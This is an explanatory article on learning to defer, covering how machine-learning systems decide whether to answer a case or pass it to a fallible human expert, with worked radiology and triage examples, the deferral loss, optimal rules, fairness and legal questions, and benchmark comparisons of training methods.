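# Learning to defer to fallible human experts

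## What it means to defer to a fallible expert

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods for dividing decisions between a computer model and a person. The system either decides a case or passes it to a human expert. It learns which to do from records of earlier cases, including some that the model got wrong and some that the human got wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the problem in 2018. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues note in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) that online platforms already split content moderation roughly this way, with software catching the plainly prohibited posts and people, who know the cultural context, judging the ambiguous ones.

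Deciding when to defer is difficult because the expert can be wrong. If the expert never erred, the system could hand over every case, and the only remaining concern would be the expert's time.

### An X-ray reader and a radiologist

A hospital might run an AI reader over its chest X-rays. The AI either reports an image itself, without a radiologist looking at it, or puts the image on a radiologist's list. Systems close to this exist. The company Oxipit holds a CE mark, the European clearance for medical devices, for software that independently reports chest X-rays showing no abnormalities, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. But British law still requires a human to sign every report. In breast screening, the Berlin firm Vara received a similar clearance in September 2026. Its software closes the clearly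 normal mammograms and sends each of the others to at least one radiologist, as Constantin reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026).

The radiologist a model defers to makes mistakes too. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Louis Plesner and colleagues collected 1,961 chest X-rays and their radiology reports from four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists labelled every image afresh and judged 1,231 "remarkable", meaning they showed a clinically significant finding. The original reports had called 158 of these, about one in eight, unremarkable. When set to miss at most 2% of the remarkable images, a commercial AI tool could correctly clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, depending on the exact setting.

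So neither reader is safe to trust with everything, and the hospital has to decide who reads what.

### The deferral loss

The standard notation has five symbols.

- x is the case, here the image as the AI receives it.
- y is the true label, for instance "normal" or "abnormal".
- m is the expert's decision about the same case, which may differ from y.
- h is the classifier, the part of the system that predicts a label; h(x) is its prediction.
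- r is the rejector, the part that decides who answers: r(x) = 0 means that the classifier's label stands, and r(x) = 1 means that the case goes to the expert.

The deferral loss is the error rate of the whole arrangement. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y] ]

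The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each bracket registers one mistake. When the rejector keeps an image, r(x) is 0, so the second product vanishes and only the classifier's mistake counts. When the rejector passes the image on, the first product vanishes and only the radiologist's mistake counts. E is the average over cases, their true labels and the expert's decisions m, which the theory treats as random because the same radiologist might read the same image differently on another day.

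The Danish figures illustrate the two terms. At its loosest setting, the tool would clear about 385 of the 730 unremarkable images and, by mistake, about 25 of the remarkable ones. These roughly 410 images are a fifth of the total. This share is the coverage, the fraction of cases that the system answers without the expert. The 25 misses add about 1.3 percentage points to the deferral loss. The rest of the loss depends on the radiologists' errors on the other 1,551 images, which form the deferred set. Those errors can't be calculated from the radiologists' 158 misses over all the images, because some of those misses may be among the images the tool would have cleared, and because false alarms also count as errors. The expert's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the deferred cases, which determines the rest of the loss.

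The zero-one loss counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. It is convenient but often wrong for medicine. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies in which AI sorted chest X-rays alone, with coverage from 15.0% to 99.8%. In the study with the highest coverage, on just over a million Indian X-rays, the AI made only 1,015 errors, an error rate of 0.1%. But in 1,011 of those errors it called an abnormal image normal, so it missed a third of the 3,033 abnormal images. The AI still does very well by the zero-one loss, because that loss counts a missed abnormality the same as any other error.

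The remedy is to weight mistakes by their severity. Mozannar and Sontag's general version replaces the two brackets with any two loss functions, one for the classifier's answer and one for the expert's, so a missed tumour can count for more than a needless scan. An added penalty for each referral can represent the radiologist's time. However, most of the theory uses the zero-one version.

The expert may also have side information, meaning facts about a case that the model cannot see. A radiologist may know that a patient is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, and Nash and colleagues point out that such a patient may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. Side information can therefore let a human beat even the best possible classifier of the image alone. The system lacks this information when it decides whether to defer, so it can estimate only the expert-correctness probability,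 P(m = y | x), which is the chance that the expert is right given what the model can see. The rule that minimises the deferral loss compares this probability with the classifier's own chance of being right.

### Abstention, advice and larger models

Several neighbouring ideas look much like learning to defer, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The oldest is abstention with a fixed penalty, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970. The system may decline to answer, and each refusal incurs a constant penalty c, whatever happens to the case afterwards. This replaces the expert's error 1[m ≠ y] in the formula above with c, so abstention is a special case of deferral in which the expert's loss is the same for every case. The best policy is to answer only when at least 1 − c confident. With c = 0.1, the AI keeps an image if it is at least 90% sure and refuses otherwise. Selective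 prediction, a closely related approach, has no such penalty and instead sets a target for coverage, as Ruggieri and Pugnana explain in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (2025).

Neither scheme requires any information about who handles the refused cases. Suppose the AI has 85% confidence in its answer on each of two images, one showing a plain rib fracture and the other a faint nodule. The radiologist is right 95% of the time on fractures like this one and 70% of the time on nodules like this one. With c = 0.1, an abstaining system refuses both images. A system that has learned to defer sends the fracture to the radiologist but keeps the nodule, because its own answer there is more likely to be right. The Danish tool is an abstaining system, since it compares its own score with a threshold and doesn't consider how well radiologists read each kind of image.

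Advice differs from deferral in who makes the final decision. A radiologist who consults a model's output before writing the report still decides every case. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of advice called human oversight, in which a dermatologist sees a photograph of a skin lesion together with the machine's diagnosis, and accepts or rejects it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy trained to decide, case by case, whether to show a person supporting information, such as a model's prediction. The mathematics looks almost identical to deferral, since the objective also has two terms and a switch between them. But the terms are the human's error with and without the information, so the person decides either way. In learning to defer, no human decides the cases that the system keeps, which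 saves labour and makes deferral more consequential than advice.

In what is often called a cascade, a small, inexpensive model handles the easy inputs and passes the hard ones to a larger, more expensive model. The formula is the same as for deferring to a human, with the second model's answer in place of m, and Ruggieri and Pugnana present deferral to a human as an instance of the general scheme for choosing between predictors. The differences are practical. Engineers can retrain a second model and run it over a whole training set whenever they like, whereas a human expert is already trained, answers only a limited number of cases, and may be inconsistent. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, complain that most existing methods ignore these complications and would apply just as well to a black-box software service. The complaint seems fair, since nothing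 in the deferral loss indicates that m came from a person. Anything specific to humans has to enter through the data or the assumptions.

### Scores, probabilities and a smooth substitute for errors

A modern classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to reduce some measure of error on the training cases. At each step, the computer works out the slope, which shows which way the error would move if a given parameter increased slightly.

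For an image x, the classifier computes a score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2 for "normal" and 0 for "abnormal" become 7.39 / 8.39 and 1 / 8.39, or about 88% and 12%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. These probabilities are positive and add up to one, but they are often poorly calibrated, meaning that images given an 88% probability of being normal may not turn out to be normal 88% of the time.

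Now suppose that the image is actually abnormal, so the classifier has made one error. A training step that lowers the score for "normal" from 2 to 1.8 is an improvement, because it raises the probability of "abnormal" from 12% to 14%. But the answer is still "normal", so the error count is still 1. Small changes to the parameters leave the count unchanged almost everywhere and make it jump at a few points. The slope is therefore zero or does not exist, so a training method that relies on slopes cannot use it to improve the classifier. Punzi and colleagues state formally that the zero-one loss is neither continuous nor differentiable, and that minimising it directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

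Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. For classification, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. In the example, the small step lowers the cross-entropy from 2.13 to 1.95, so the improvement is measurable long before the model's answer changes.

The deferral loss has the same defect in two places, because the choice of label and the choice of who answers are both abrupt switches. Mozannar and Sontag handle this by treating "defer" as one more option, with its own score alongside the class scores. The system defers when that score is at least as high as all the others. They then need a smooth loss over all these scores whose minimum gives the same decisions as the minimum of the deferral loss. Finding one is difficult, and some natural candidates fail.

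### Four assumptions

The standard setting takes four things for granted.

1. The expert's decisions are on record for the training cases. The methods learn from triples of case, true label and expert decision, and Mozannar and Sontag call access to such samples a reasonable assumption. For X-rays that a hospital has already read, it is. Elsewhere somebody has to pay experts to work through the training set, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) criticises earlier theory for generally treating this information as given, or as available without a budget. Deployment also cuts off the supply: once the AI reports normal images alone, no human reading of them exists unless the hospital has radiologists read a sample anyway.

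2. Somebody knows the true label independently of the expert. In the Danish study fresh readers supplied it, with a third radiologist to settle disagreements over the missed findings. That is better than the routine report, but it is still human judgment. Some popular test data fall well short of this. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, use a hate-speech collection in which three people label each tweet and the majority vote counts as the truth. If one of those three then plays the expert, the expert has helped to set the standard for judging the expert.

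3. The expert's accuracy is stable. A rejector that learned from last year's readings treats them as a guide to this afternoon's. Mou and colleagues observe that most work in the field assumes fixed reliability, although people tire and their biases shift. Some papers concede the point openly: *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour among the things that its analysis does not cover.

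4. The act of deferring does not change the expert's accuracy. A radiologist could be perfectly steady from morning to evening and still violate this one, because the system alters the pile of work itself. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who stop seeing normal images will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that a list made up only of hard cases will tire them and lead to more errors. Pesenti and colleagues tested the assumption on 226 people who classified images of galaxies, and found that the mix of deferred cases did affect how accurately people judged them.

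## The optimal rule for deferring

The deferral loss is an average over cases. If the rejector can be any function, its decision on one case doesn't constrain its decision on another, so minimising the expected error on each case separately minimises the average.

Take a single image x. If the system keeps it and answers with label k, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − P(y = k | x). The best available answer is the most probable label, which leaves an error of 1 − max_k P(y = k | x). If the system passes the image on, the error is 1 − P(m = y | x). Deferring is therefore at least as good as answering whenever

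P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

This is the Bayes-optimal rule, meaning the best possible rule when the true probabilities are known, and Mozannar and Sontag prove that it minimises the deferral loss. When the two sides are equal, deferring and predicting are equally good. If the classifier is already fixed and imperfect, the right-hand side becomes its probability of being correct, P(y = h(x) | x).

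### An example with three types of case

Suppose that cases come in three types, which the system can tell apart.

| Type | Share of cases | Model right | Human right | Human's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 97% | 92% | −5 points |
| B | 30% | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| C | 10% | 60% | 85% | +25 points |

The model alone scores 0.6 × 97 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 88.2%, and the human alone scores 86.2%. Someone who saw only those two totals would probably automate everything.

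Someone who knew the model's accuracy on each type of case, but only the human's average accuracy, would defer wherever the model's accuracy is below that average, 86.2%. The human would then handle types B and C, and the team's accuracy would be 89.2%. This is better than the human or the model alone, but it sends the human all the type B cases, on which the human is less accurate than the model. The human's average doesn't show this weakness because most cases are type A, which is easy for everyone. This rule is in effect Chow's abstention rule with a fixed penalty of 0.138, the human's average error.

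The optimal rule defers only type C and scores 90.7%. The human also reads only 10% of the cases instead of 40%. But using the rule requires knowing the human's accuracy on each type, and estimating that from data is a separate problem.

### Fees and unequal costs

If each consultation carries a penalty c, the system defers when the human's advantage is at least c. The penalty is measured in errors, so c = 0.1 means that a hospital would accept one extra error to avoid ten referrals. In the example, the system defers on type C unless c exceeds 0.25.

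When some errors are worse than others, the system calculates the expected loss for each label k by adding up the loss from answering k under every possible true label, weighted by that true label's probability. It finds the label with the lowest expected loss, and defers if the expert's expected loss plus the fee is lower than that.

Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being abnormal, and the loss is 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. On similar images, the radiologist misses 10% of abnormal cases and raises a false alarm on 20% of normal ones. A system that maximizes accuracy would keep the image, because "normal" is right 90% of the time and the radiologist only 81%. But deferring has the lowest expected loss, at 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.38, compared with 0.1 × 20 = 2 for answering "normal" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for answering "abnormal". The probability that the expert is correct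 is no longer enough to decide whether to defer, because the expected loss depends on how often the expert makes each kind of mistake.

### How a human can beat the best possible classifier

The human's 25-point lead on type C might only mean that the model is poor. A human who sees only x cannot be more accurate than the best possible classifier of x.

Such a human's answer has no connection with the truth except through x, and the chance of being right is

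P(m = y | x) = Σ_k P(m = k | x) · P(y = k | x)

This is a weighted average of the class probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If 60% of images like this one are normal, a radiologist who calls 70% of them normal is right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time, while always answering "normal" would be right 60% of the time.

Side information, such as the patient's history, removes this ceiling, but the rejector doesn't have it and so can make the wrong choice for some patients. Suppose that 80% of type C patients have an informative history, and that the radiologist is right on 95% of them and 45% of the others, which still averages to 85%. If the model is right on 60% of both groups, the ideal policy would leave the patients without an informative history to the model and reach 88% on type C. The rejector can't tell the two groups apart, so it sends everyone to the radiologist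 and gets 85%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable unless the hidden information never changes whether the model or the human is better.

Handing over the whole case can also discard useful information the model has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example with four labels in which the model's input narrows the answer to two, and the human has the fact needed to decide between those two. Each alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better, yet a model that received the human's fact would always be right. The optimal deferral rule is therefore optimal only among systems in which either the model or the human answers alone.

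### Testing whether the human knows something extra

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose testing whether a human can tell apart pairs of cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish. They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. The standard algorithm for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

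The researchers paired patients with the same nine values and swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients differed in both decision and outcome. Among 1,000 pairs with identical values, 44 did. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have an adverse outcome (urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission) and discharged the other. In the remaining 2, they had done the reverse. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine values, the split should be roughly even, as with 44 coin tosses.

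Some of that agreement may exist only because a patient must be admitted to receive urgent treatment during the stay. Alur and colleagues respond that separate specialists usually decide on the treatment, and that the records show readmissions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to settings where the human's action is meant to change the outcome. It examines whether college advisers' choices of whom to help predict students' results beyond what the administrative data can explain.

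The same emergency doctors were right only 55% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule that admits everyone with a score above 7. They admitted 86% of patients when about 42% needed it. But they missed 1% of the patients who needed admission, while the rule missed 27%, so accuracy alone is a bad measure here. Still, a human can have real side information and do worse than an algorithm on average.

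No two X-rays are identical, so pairing doesn't work for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with groups of cases that a given class of algorithms can't tell apart. Within such a group, the predictions of every algorithm in the class are almost uncorrelated with the truth. They tested eight leading X-ray models on 500 images for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. All eight models predicted atelectasis in 148 patients (29.6%). Three radiologists were no better than the models overall, but they identified some of the healthy patients in this group.

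Deferring the group to the radiologists would gain next to nothing under the zero-one loss. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without, so the models make 42 errors. Two of the radiologists make 41 errors each and the third makes 51, because for each healthy patient they clear, they miss about one collapse or more. Their answers are better suited to being combined with the models, as Alur and colleagues do by fitting a separate prediction from the human's answer within each group. One radiologist's "yes" raises the probability of a collapse from 72% to 79%, and a "no" lowers it to 49%.

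These radiologists also saw only the X-ray. They had skill that the eight models lacked, rather than side information in the strict sense, and a better model might acquire that skill.

### When the expert can take only so many cases

Radiologists have limited time, so a hospital may want the best rule that defers at most a share b of cases. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) shows that this rule is again a threshold, applied to the human's expected advantage in each case, which is the model's expected loss minus the human's. The hospital ranks the cases by this advantage and defers from the top, stopping when the share reaches b or the advantage falls to zero.

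Neither the human's accuracy nor the model's is enough by itself to rank cases for deferral. In the three-type example, ranking by the human's accuracy would defer type A first and lose 5 points on every case. Ranking by the model's uncertainty correctly starts with type C, but under a cap of 40% it would then fill the remaining places with type B, while the optimal rule leaves them empty.

With a cap of 5%, only half of the type C cases can be deferred, but a strict threshold takes all of them or none because they all have the same advantage. Tossing a coin for each case solves this and gives 88.2 + 0.05 × 25 = 89.45%. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that without such randomness the capped problem is NP-hard in general, because it includes the problem of choosing which items of different sizes and values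 to pack into a bag of limited size. With randomness it becomes a linear programme, which is much easier to solve. Exact ties should be rare with real images, so the coin toss would seldom matter in practice.

A cap on referrals and a fee for each referral lead to the same kind of threshold, because one can raise the fee until the referrals fit under the cap. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that the fee is the cap's Lagrange multiplier, which is the value of the last available place. When cases wait in a queue, that value changes. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the threshold depends on the length of the expert's queue and the time left, and the system has to accept the model's answer once the queue is full. Dividing work among several experts adds further limits.

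### Changing coverage without retraining

A rejector that has learned only a yes or no for one fee is hard to adjust. If two radiologists go on leave, for example, the hospital needs a higher fee and may have to retrain the rejector.

The alternative is a scoring function, which gives every case a number instead of a yes or no. To defer 20% of cases, the hospital sets the threshold at the score that 20% of cases in a held-out sample exceed. In *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, Ponomarev (2026) trains a model to rank cases by the expected benefit of deferring them, and reports better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs labeled by people.

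Soen and colleagues build such a score from a density ratio. They imagine reweighting the stream of cases so that the model does well on it, without straying too far from the real stream. In the version closest to the optimal rule, each case gets a weight proportional to exp(−expected loss / γ), where γ controls how far the reweighting may go. They do the same for the expert and divide one weight by the other:

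ρ(x) ∝ exp(−(model's expected loss − expert's expected loss) / γ)

The exponent contains the human's advantage, so ρ is low where the human is better. Each threshold on ρ corresponds to some fee. With γ = 0.5 and ignoring a constant, ρ is about 1.11 for types A and B and 0.61 for type C.

The expected losses aren't known in advance, so the ratio has to be learned from training data. Each training case appears twice, once tagged "model" and once tagged "expert". With the zero-one loss and γ = 0.5, a copy has weight 1 if the tagged party was right and about 0.14 if it was wrong. A scorer then learns to predict the tag from x. Where the expert is usually right and the model is often wrong, the "expert" copies have more weight and the score shifts towards deferral.

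This trainable version averages the weights instead of the losses, which can change the ranking. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time and the expert 60% on one group of cases, and 80% and 91% on a second group. The expert's advantage is larger in the second group, but the ratio is about 0.90 there and 0.87 in the first, so the system would wrongly defer the first group before the second. The proof that the method recovers the optimal rule under the zero-one loss requires separate values of γ for the model and the expert, chosen to suit the fee, and changing γ means retraining. Moving only the threshold is therefore an approximation.

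Varying the threshold of a single trained scorer seems to work decently. Soen and colleagues found that this method performed about as well as its rivals on clean images, and usually came first or second when they corrupted the training data or made the expert a specialist. A simpler method, which predicts the difference in correctness directly, beat it in two of the corrupted settings but failed badly in another. All the "experts" in these experiments were image classifiers, mostly larger ones, so the results are weak evidence about human experts.

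### Responsibility and the right to a human decision

One objection is that some decisions should belong to a person even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, partly supports this view by restricting decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects the article with an €825 million fine on Uber. In the three-type example, giving every case to the human would lower accuracy from 90.7% to 86.2%, or 45 more wrong decisions in every thousand.

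Legal scholars who have examined the right to a human decision are often sceptical of it. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq (2020) considers the possible justifications in *A Right to a Human Decision* and finds each inadequate. Huq would prefer a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and wants people involved before, after and above the automated decision instead.

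Much of what defenders of a right to a human decision want can be expressed mathematically, though often as a constraint rather than a penalty in the objective. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of this right.

- A right to exclude machines from certain decisions sets r(x) = 1 for those cases, whatever the probabilities.
- A right to opt out makes the person's request part of x and sets r(x) = 1 for anyone who makes it.
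- A right to contest a decision before a human reviewer comes after the system has answered, so it needs a second stage with errors and costs of its own.

A deferral rule can also restrict only one kind of decision. *AllotNet* (2026), on allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but forbids it to reject anyone on its own. A deferral system could follow that rule by assigning an infinite loss to any rejection by the classifier.

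Rewarding the system for each human decision is a less suitable way to protect a right to one, because the right would then depend on how well the model performs. In the example, a bonus of just over 5 points per human decision would send every case to the human. But if the model later improved by a few points, the same bonus would let cases go back to the model.

Charusaie and Samadi derive the optimal rule under any constraint that is an average over cases, such as equal approval rates across groups, provided the constraint doesn't depend on what the party who wasn't chosen would have answered. A fairness constraint has to apply to the whole system, because a fair classifier and a fair human can still produce unfair decisions together. Suppose a classifier and a loan officer each approve half of the applicants in each of two groups, but opposite halves. A rejector could get everyone in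 one group approved and everyone in the other refused by choosing which party decides each case.

Somebody also has to choose the costs. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls the choice of how much risk of error to accept an ethical decision. Whoever sets the cost of a missed tumour bears some responsibility for the cases that no human sees.

The deferral loss does not depend on how the human decides. The symbol m stands only for the human's answer, not for the reasons behind it or whether the person affected had a chance to be heard. An official who signs a refusal without reading it and one who refuses after spending an hour with the applicant produce the same m and therefore the same loss.

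## Training the classifier and the rejector together or separately

The optimal rule defers whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Estimating the two probabilities separately is the obvious way to apply this rule, but it trains the classifier without regard to the expert's mistakes. Training the classifier and the rejector together lets the classifier specialise in the cases that the expert gets wrong.

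### Comparing two confidences

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applies the separate method to photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The researchers first trained a network to grade the photographs. They then trained two more networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the grading network's errors. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and gave the doctors those where the doctors' predicted advantage over the network was greatest.

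The doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the grading network on about 4%. The best division of the work between them had an error rate of about 3.5%, partly because automating some photographs freed up time for more doctors to read each of the others. The estimates of human error were rough because they came from a network trained to predict disagreement between doctors, and doctors can agree and all be wrong. When the researchers ranked the photographs by the true error rates instead, the results were significantly better.

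Mozannar and Sontag describe a simpler version that later papers use as a standard baseline. It uses the classifier's softmax probability as a measure of confidence, uses a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compares the two. With unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent any function, both estimates would be exact and the system would follow the optimal rule, so any failure must come from limits on the models or the data.

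### When one classifier cannot fit everyone

Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The expert is always right on the larger group, partly because of side information. A straight line can separate the labels in the smaller group but not in the larger one. If the classifier, which can draw only one straight line, is trained on its own on all the cases, the larger group dominates and the line will probably suit neither group. Joint training finds a better solution, in which the classifier's line separates the labels in the smaller group and the rejector draws a second line between the groups to send the larger one to the expert.

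Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that only two classifiers are available, Rule 1 and Rule 2.

| | Larger group (70% of cases) | Smaller group (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 right | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| Rule 2 right | 50% | 95% | 63.5% |
| Expert right | 98% | 60% | 86.6% |

Separate training picks Rule 1, which does better on average. The expert is still more accurate than Rule 1 in both groups, so the system defers every case and scores 86.6%. Joint training picks Rule 2, which does worse on its own, but the system then classifies the smaller group itself, defers the larger one and scores 97.1%.

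In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea on artificial data. In each of 200 trials, they generated two groups of cases with ten features each, drawn from Gaussian distributions, and simulated an expert who used the best possible rule for one group. They trained a linear classifier and a linear rejector on 1,000 cases. Joint training beat the separate method by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06) and matched a system that was given each case's group.

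Their surrogate loss, which the next section explains, has an adjustable weight on learning the true label in cases where the expert was right. The gain appeared only with this weight at zero, which let the classifier ignore those cases. With the weight at 0.5 or 1, joint training only matched the separate method, because the classifier was still being trained to fit every case. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss leads to the optimal rule with the weight at 1. Their proof assumes that the models can be any function, so it is little help when the classifier has to be a straight line.

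Mozannar and Sontag's second test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy and the separate method 62.33%. They attribute the gap to the small amount of data, since the separate method has to train two networks and joint training only one. The separately trained system also deferred far too few images to the expert. It classified 73% of the images itself and got 59% of those right, while the jointly trained system classified 36% and got about 72% right. With all 50,000 training images, the gap in overall accuracy shrank to about one percentage point.

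### The first deferral loss

Learning to defer began with *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. Their rejector outputs a probability of deferring, π(x), instead of a yes or no. The training loss for each case is a mixture:

(1 − π(x)) · (classifier's loss) + π(x) · (expert's loss)

Both losses are cross-entropies, so the mixture changes smoothly with the parameters. Training raises π(x) where the expert's loss is lower than the classifier's. To make the system fairer, Madras and colleagues could add a penalty for differences between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates.

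The experiments tested the method on two sets of real records, one for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend and one for predicting patients' other illnesses. The decision-makers were simulated by neural networks, each given one fact the classifier lacked. For the defendants, this fact was whether they had reoffended violently, which is a generous advantage because anyone who reoffended violently had, by definition, reoffended.

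One simulated decision-maker was accurate but ignored fairness, and another was trained to be strongly biased. With the biased one, the system deferred at different rates for Black and other defendants, which partly counteracted the bias. The researchers made a third inconsistent by flipping 30% of its predictions for younger defendants or for male patients. This decision-maker was less accurate overall than the classifier, but the combined system outperformed both because it deferred more often on the group where the decision-maker was reliable. An abstaining system did worse at every deferral rate.

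The mixture loss did badly in a later test by Mozannar and Sontag. They adapted it to CIFAR-10, and the trained system almost never deferred unless the expert was perfect on at least eight of the ten classes. Over 200 passes through the training images, the classifier's loss on them fell to nearly zero, while the expert's loss stayed at zero for a right answer and about 2.3 for a wrong one. Training therefore favored keeping cases, even though the classifier was still wrong on nearly 10% of new images. Madras and colleagues probably avoided this problem because they used very small networks and stopped training early.

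The mixture loss can also fail in the opposite direction, by making the system defer too much. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods, including a version of this loss. It came first, with 99.2% accuracy, on artificial data that linear models could handle without error. On CIFAR-10 it came last, with 55.0%. The expert, who got every image right in five classes and one in ten right in the others, would also have scored 55.0% alone, so the system had probably deferred almost everything. In both failures, the rejector was comparing training losses that did not reflect how often the classifier and the expert would be wrong.

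### A fair expert and a less fair system

Mozannar and Sontag also trained systems to label 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They measured discrimination as the gap in false positive rates (the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged) between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone had a gap of 22.6 percentage points. The simulated expert, who was right 90% of the time on both kinds of tweet, had a gap of 3 percentage points.

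Using the separate method to combine the classifier and the expert produced a gap of 0.449, about twice the classifier's own, but raised accuracy to 93.2%, from 88.3% for the classifier alone and 89.8% for the expert alone. Joint training gave a gap of 0.294, still larger than the classifier's. With an expert who was less accurate on tweets not in African-American English, the separate method's gap fell to 0.15.

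As in the loan example, the choice of who decides can itself make a system less fair, and here the researchers trained the rejector only for accuracy. Joint training lets a fairness penalty like that of Madras and colleagues change the classifier as well as the choice of who answers.

### Leaving the classifier fixed

Two-stage training fits the rejector after the classifier is finished. The rejector can compare the confidences of the classifier and the expert, or it can be trained directly on their errors. The main argument for two-stage training is that it takes less computation. Soen and colleagues point out that retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive. If a new radiologist joins the hospital, two-stage training only has to update the rejector or the model of the expert's errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can abstain,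 adds that joint training needs an algorithm designed for the particular pair of models and tends to require more computation.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) formally treat the trained classifier as one more expert, and the rejector chooses among the experts. Their guarantees for two-stage training therefore concern only the best choice among the available experts, and a different classifier might have made a better team. In the two-rule example, the team using Rule 1 scores only 86.6% even with a perfect rejector.

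Punzi and colleagues call separate training sub-optimal for this reason, but the size of the loss depends on how flexible the classifier is. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measure flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a plane it is 3. Write d_H for the classifier's VC dimension and d_R for the rejector's. With two labels and perfect training, the worst-case loss of accuracy from separate training is at least

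1 / (d_H + 1)

and, for the most favourable model classes of that flexibility, at most

d_R / d_H

For straight lines, the first formula gives 1/4, so for some combination of data and expert, training separately would do at least 25 percentage points worse than training together. If d_H is 1,000 and d_R is 10, the two bounds are about 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A flexible classifier can fit everyone well, so it has little need to specialise. It may still need the human, because flexibility can't make up for information that only the human has.

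Separate training can outperform joint training when few cases have a recorded expert decision. Joint training in its basic form uses only those cases, while separate training can fit the classifier to every case with a true label. Charusaie and colleagues found this advantage on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert. In the earlier result with 2,000 images, the expert had labelled every image, so the two findings don't conflict.

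The benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues includes nine tasks with recorded decisions by real people. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system on six of them. "Joint (2020)" is the loss by Mozannar and Sontag, and "Joint (2023)" is a newer loss by Mozannar and colleagues. "Abstention" defers whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a single tuned threshold.

| Task | Separate | Joint (2020) | Joint (2023) | Abstention |
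|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 67.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Small photographs | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Very noisy photographs | 74.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 89.9% |

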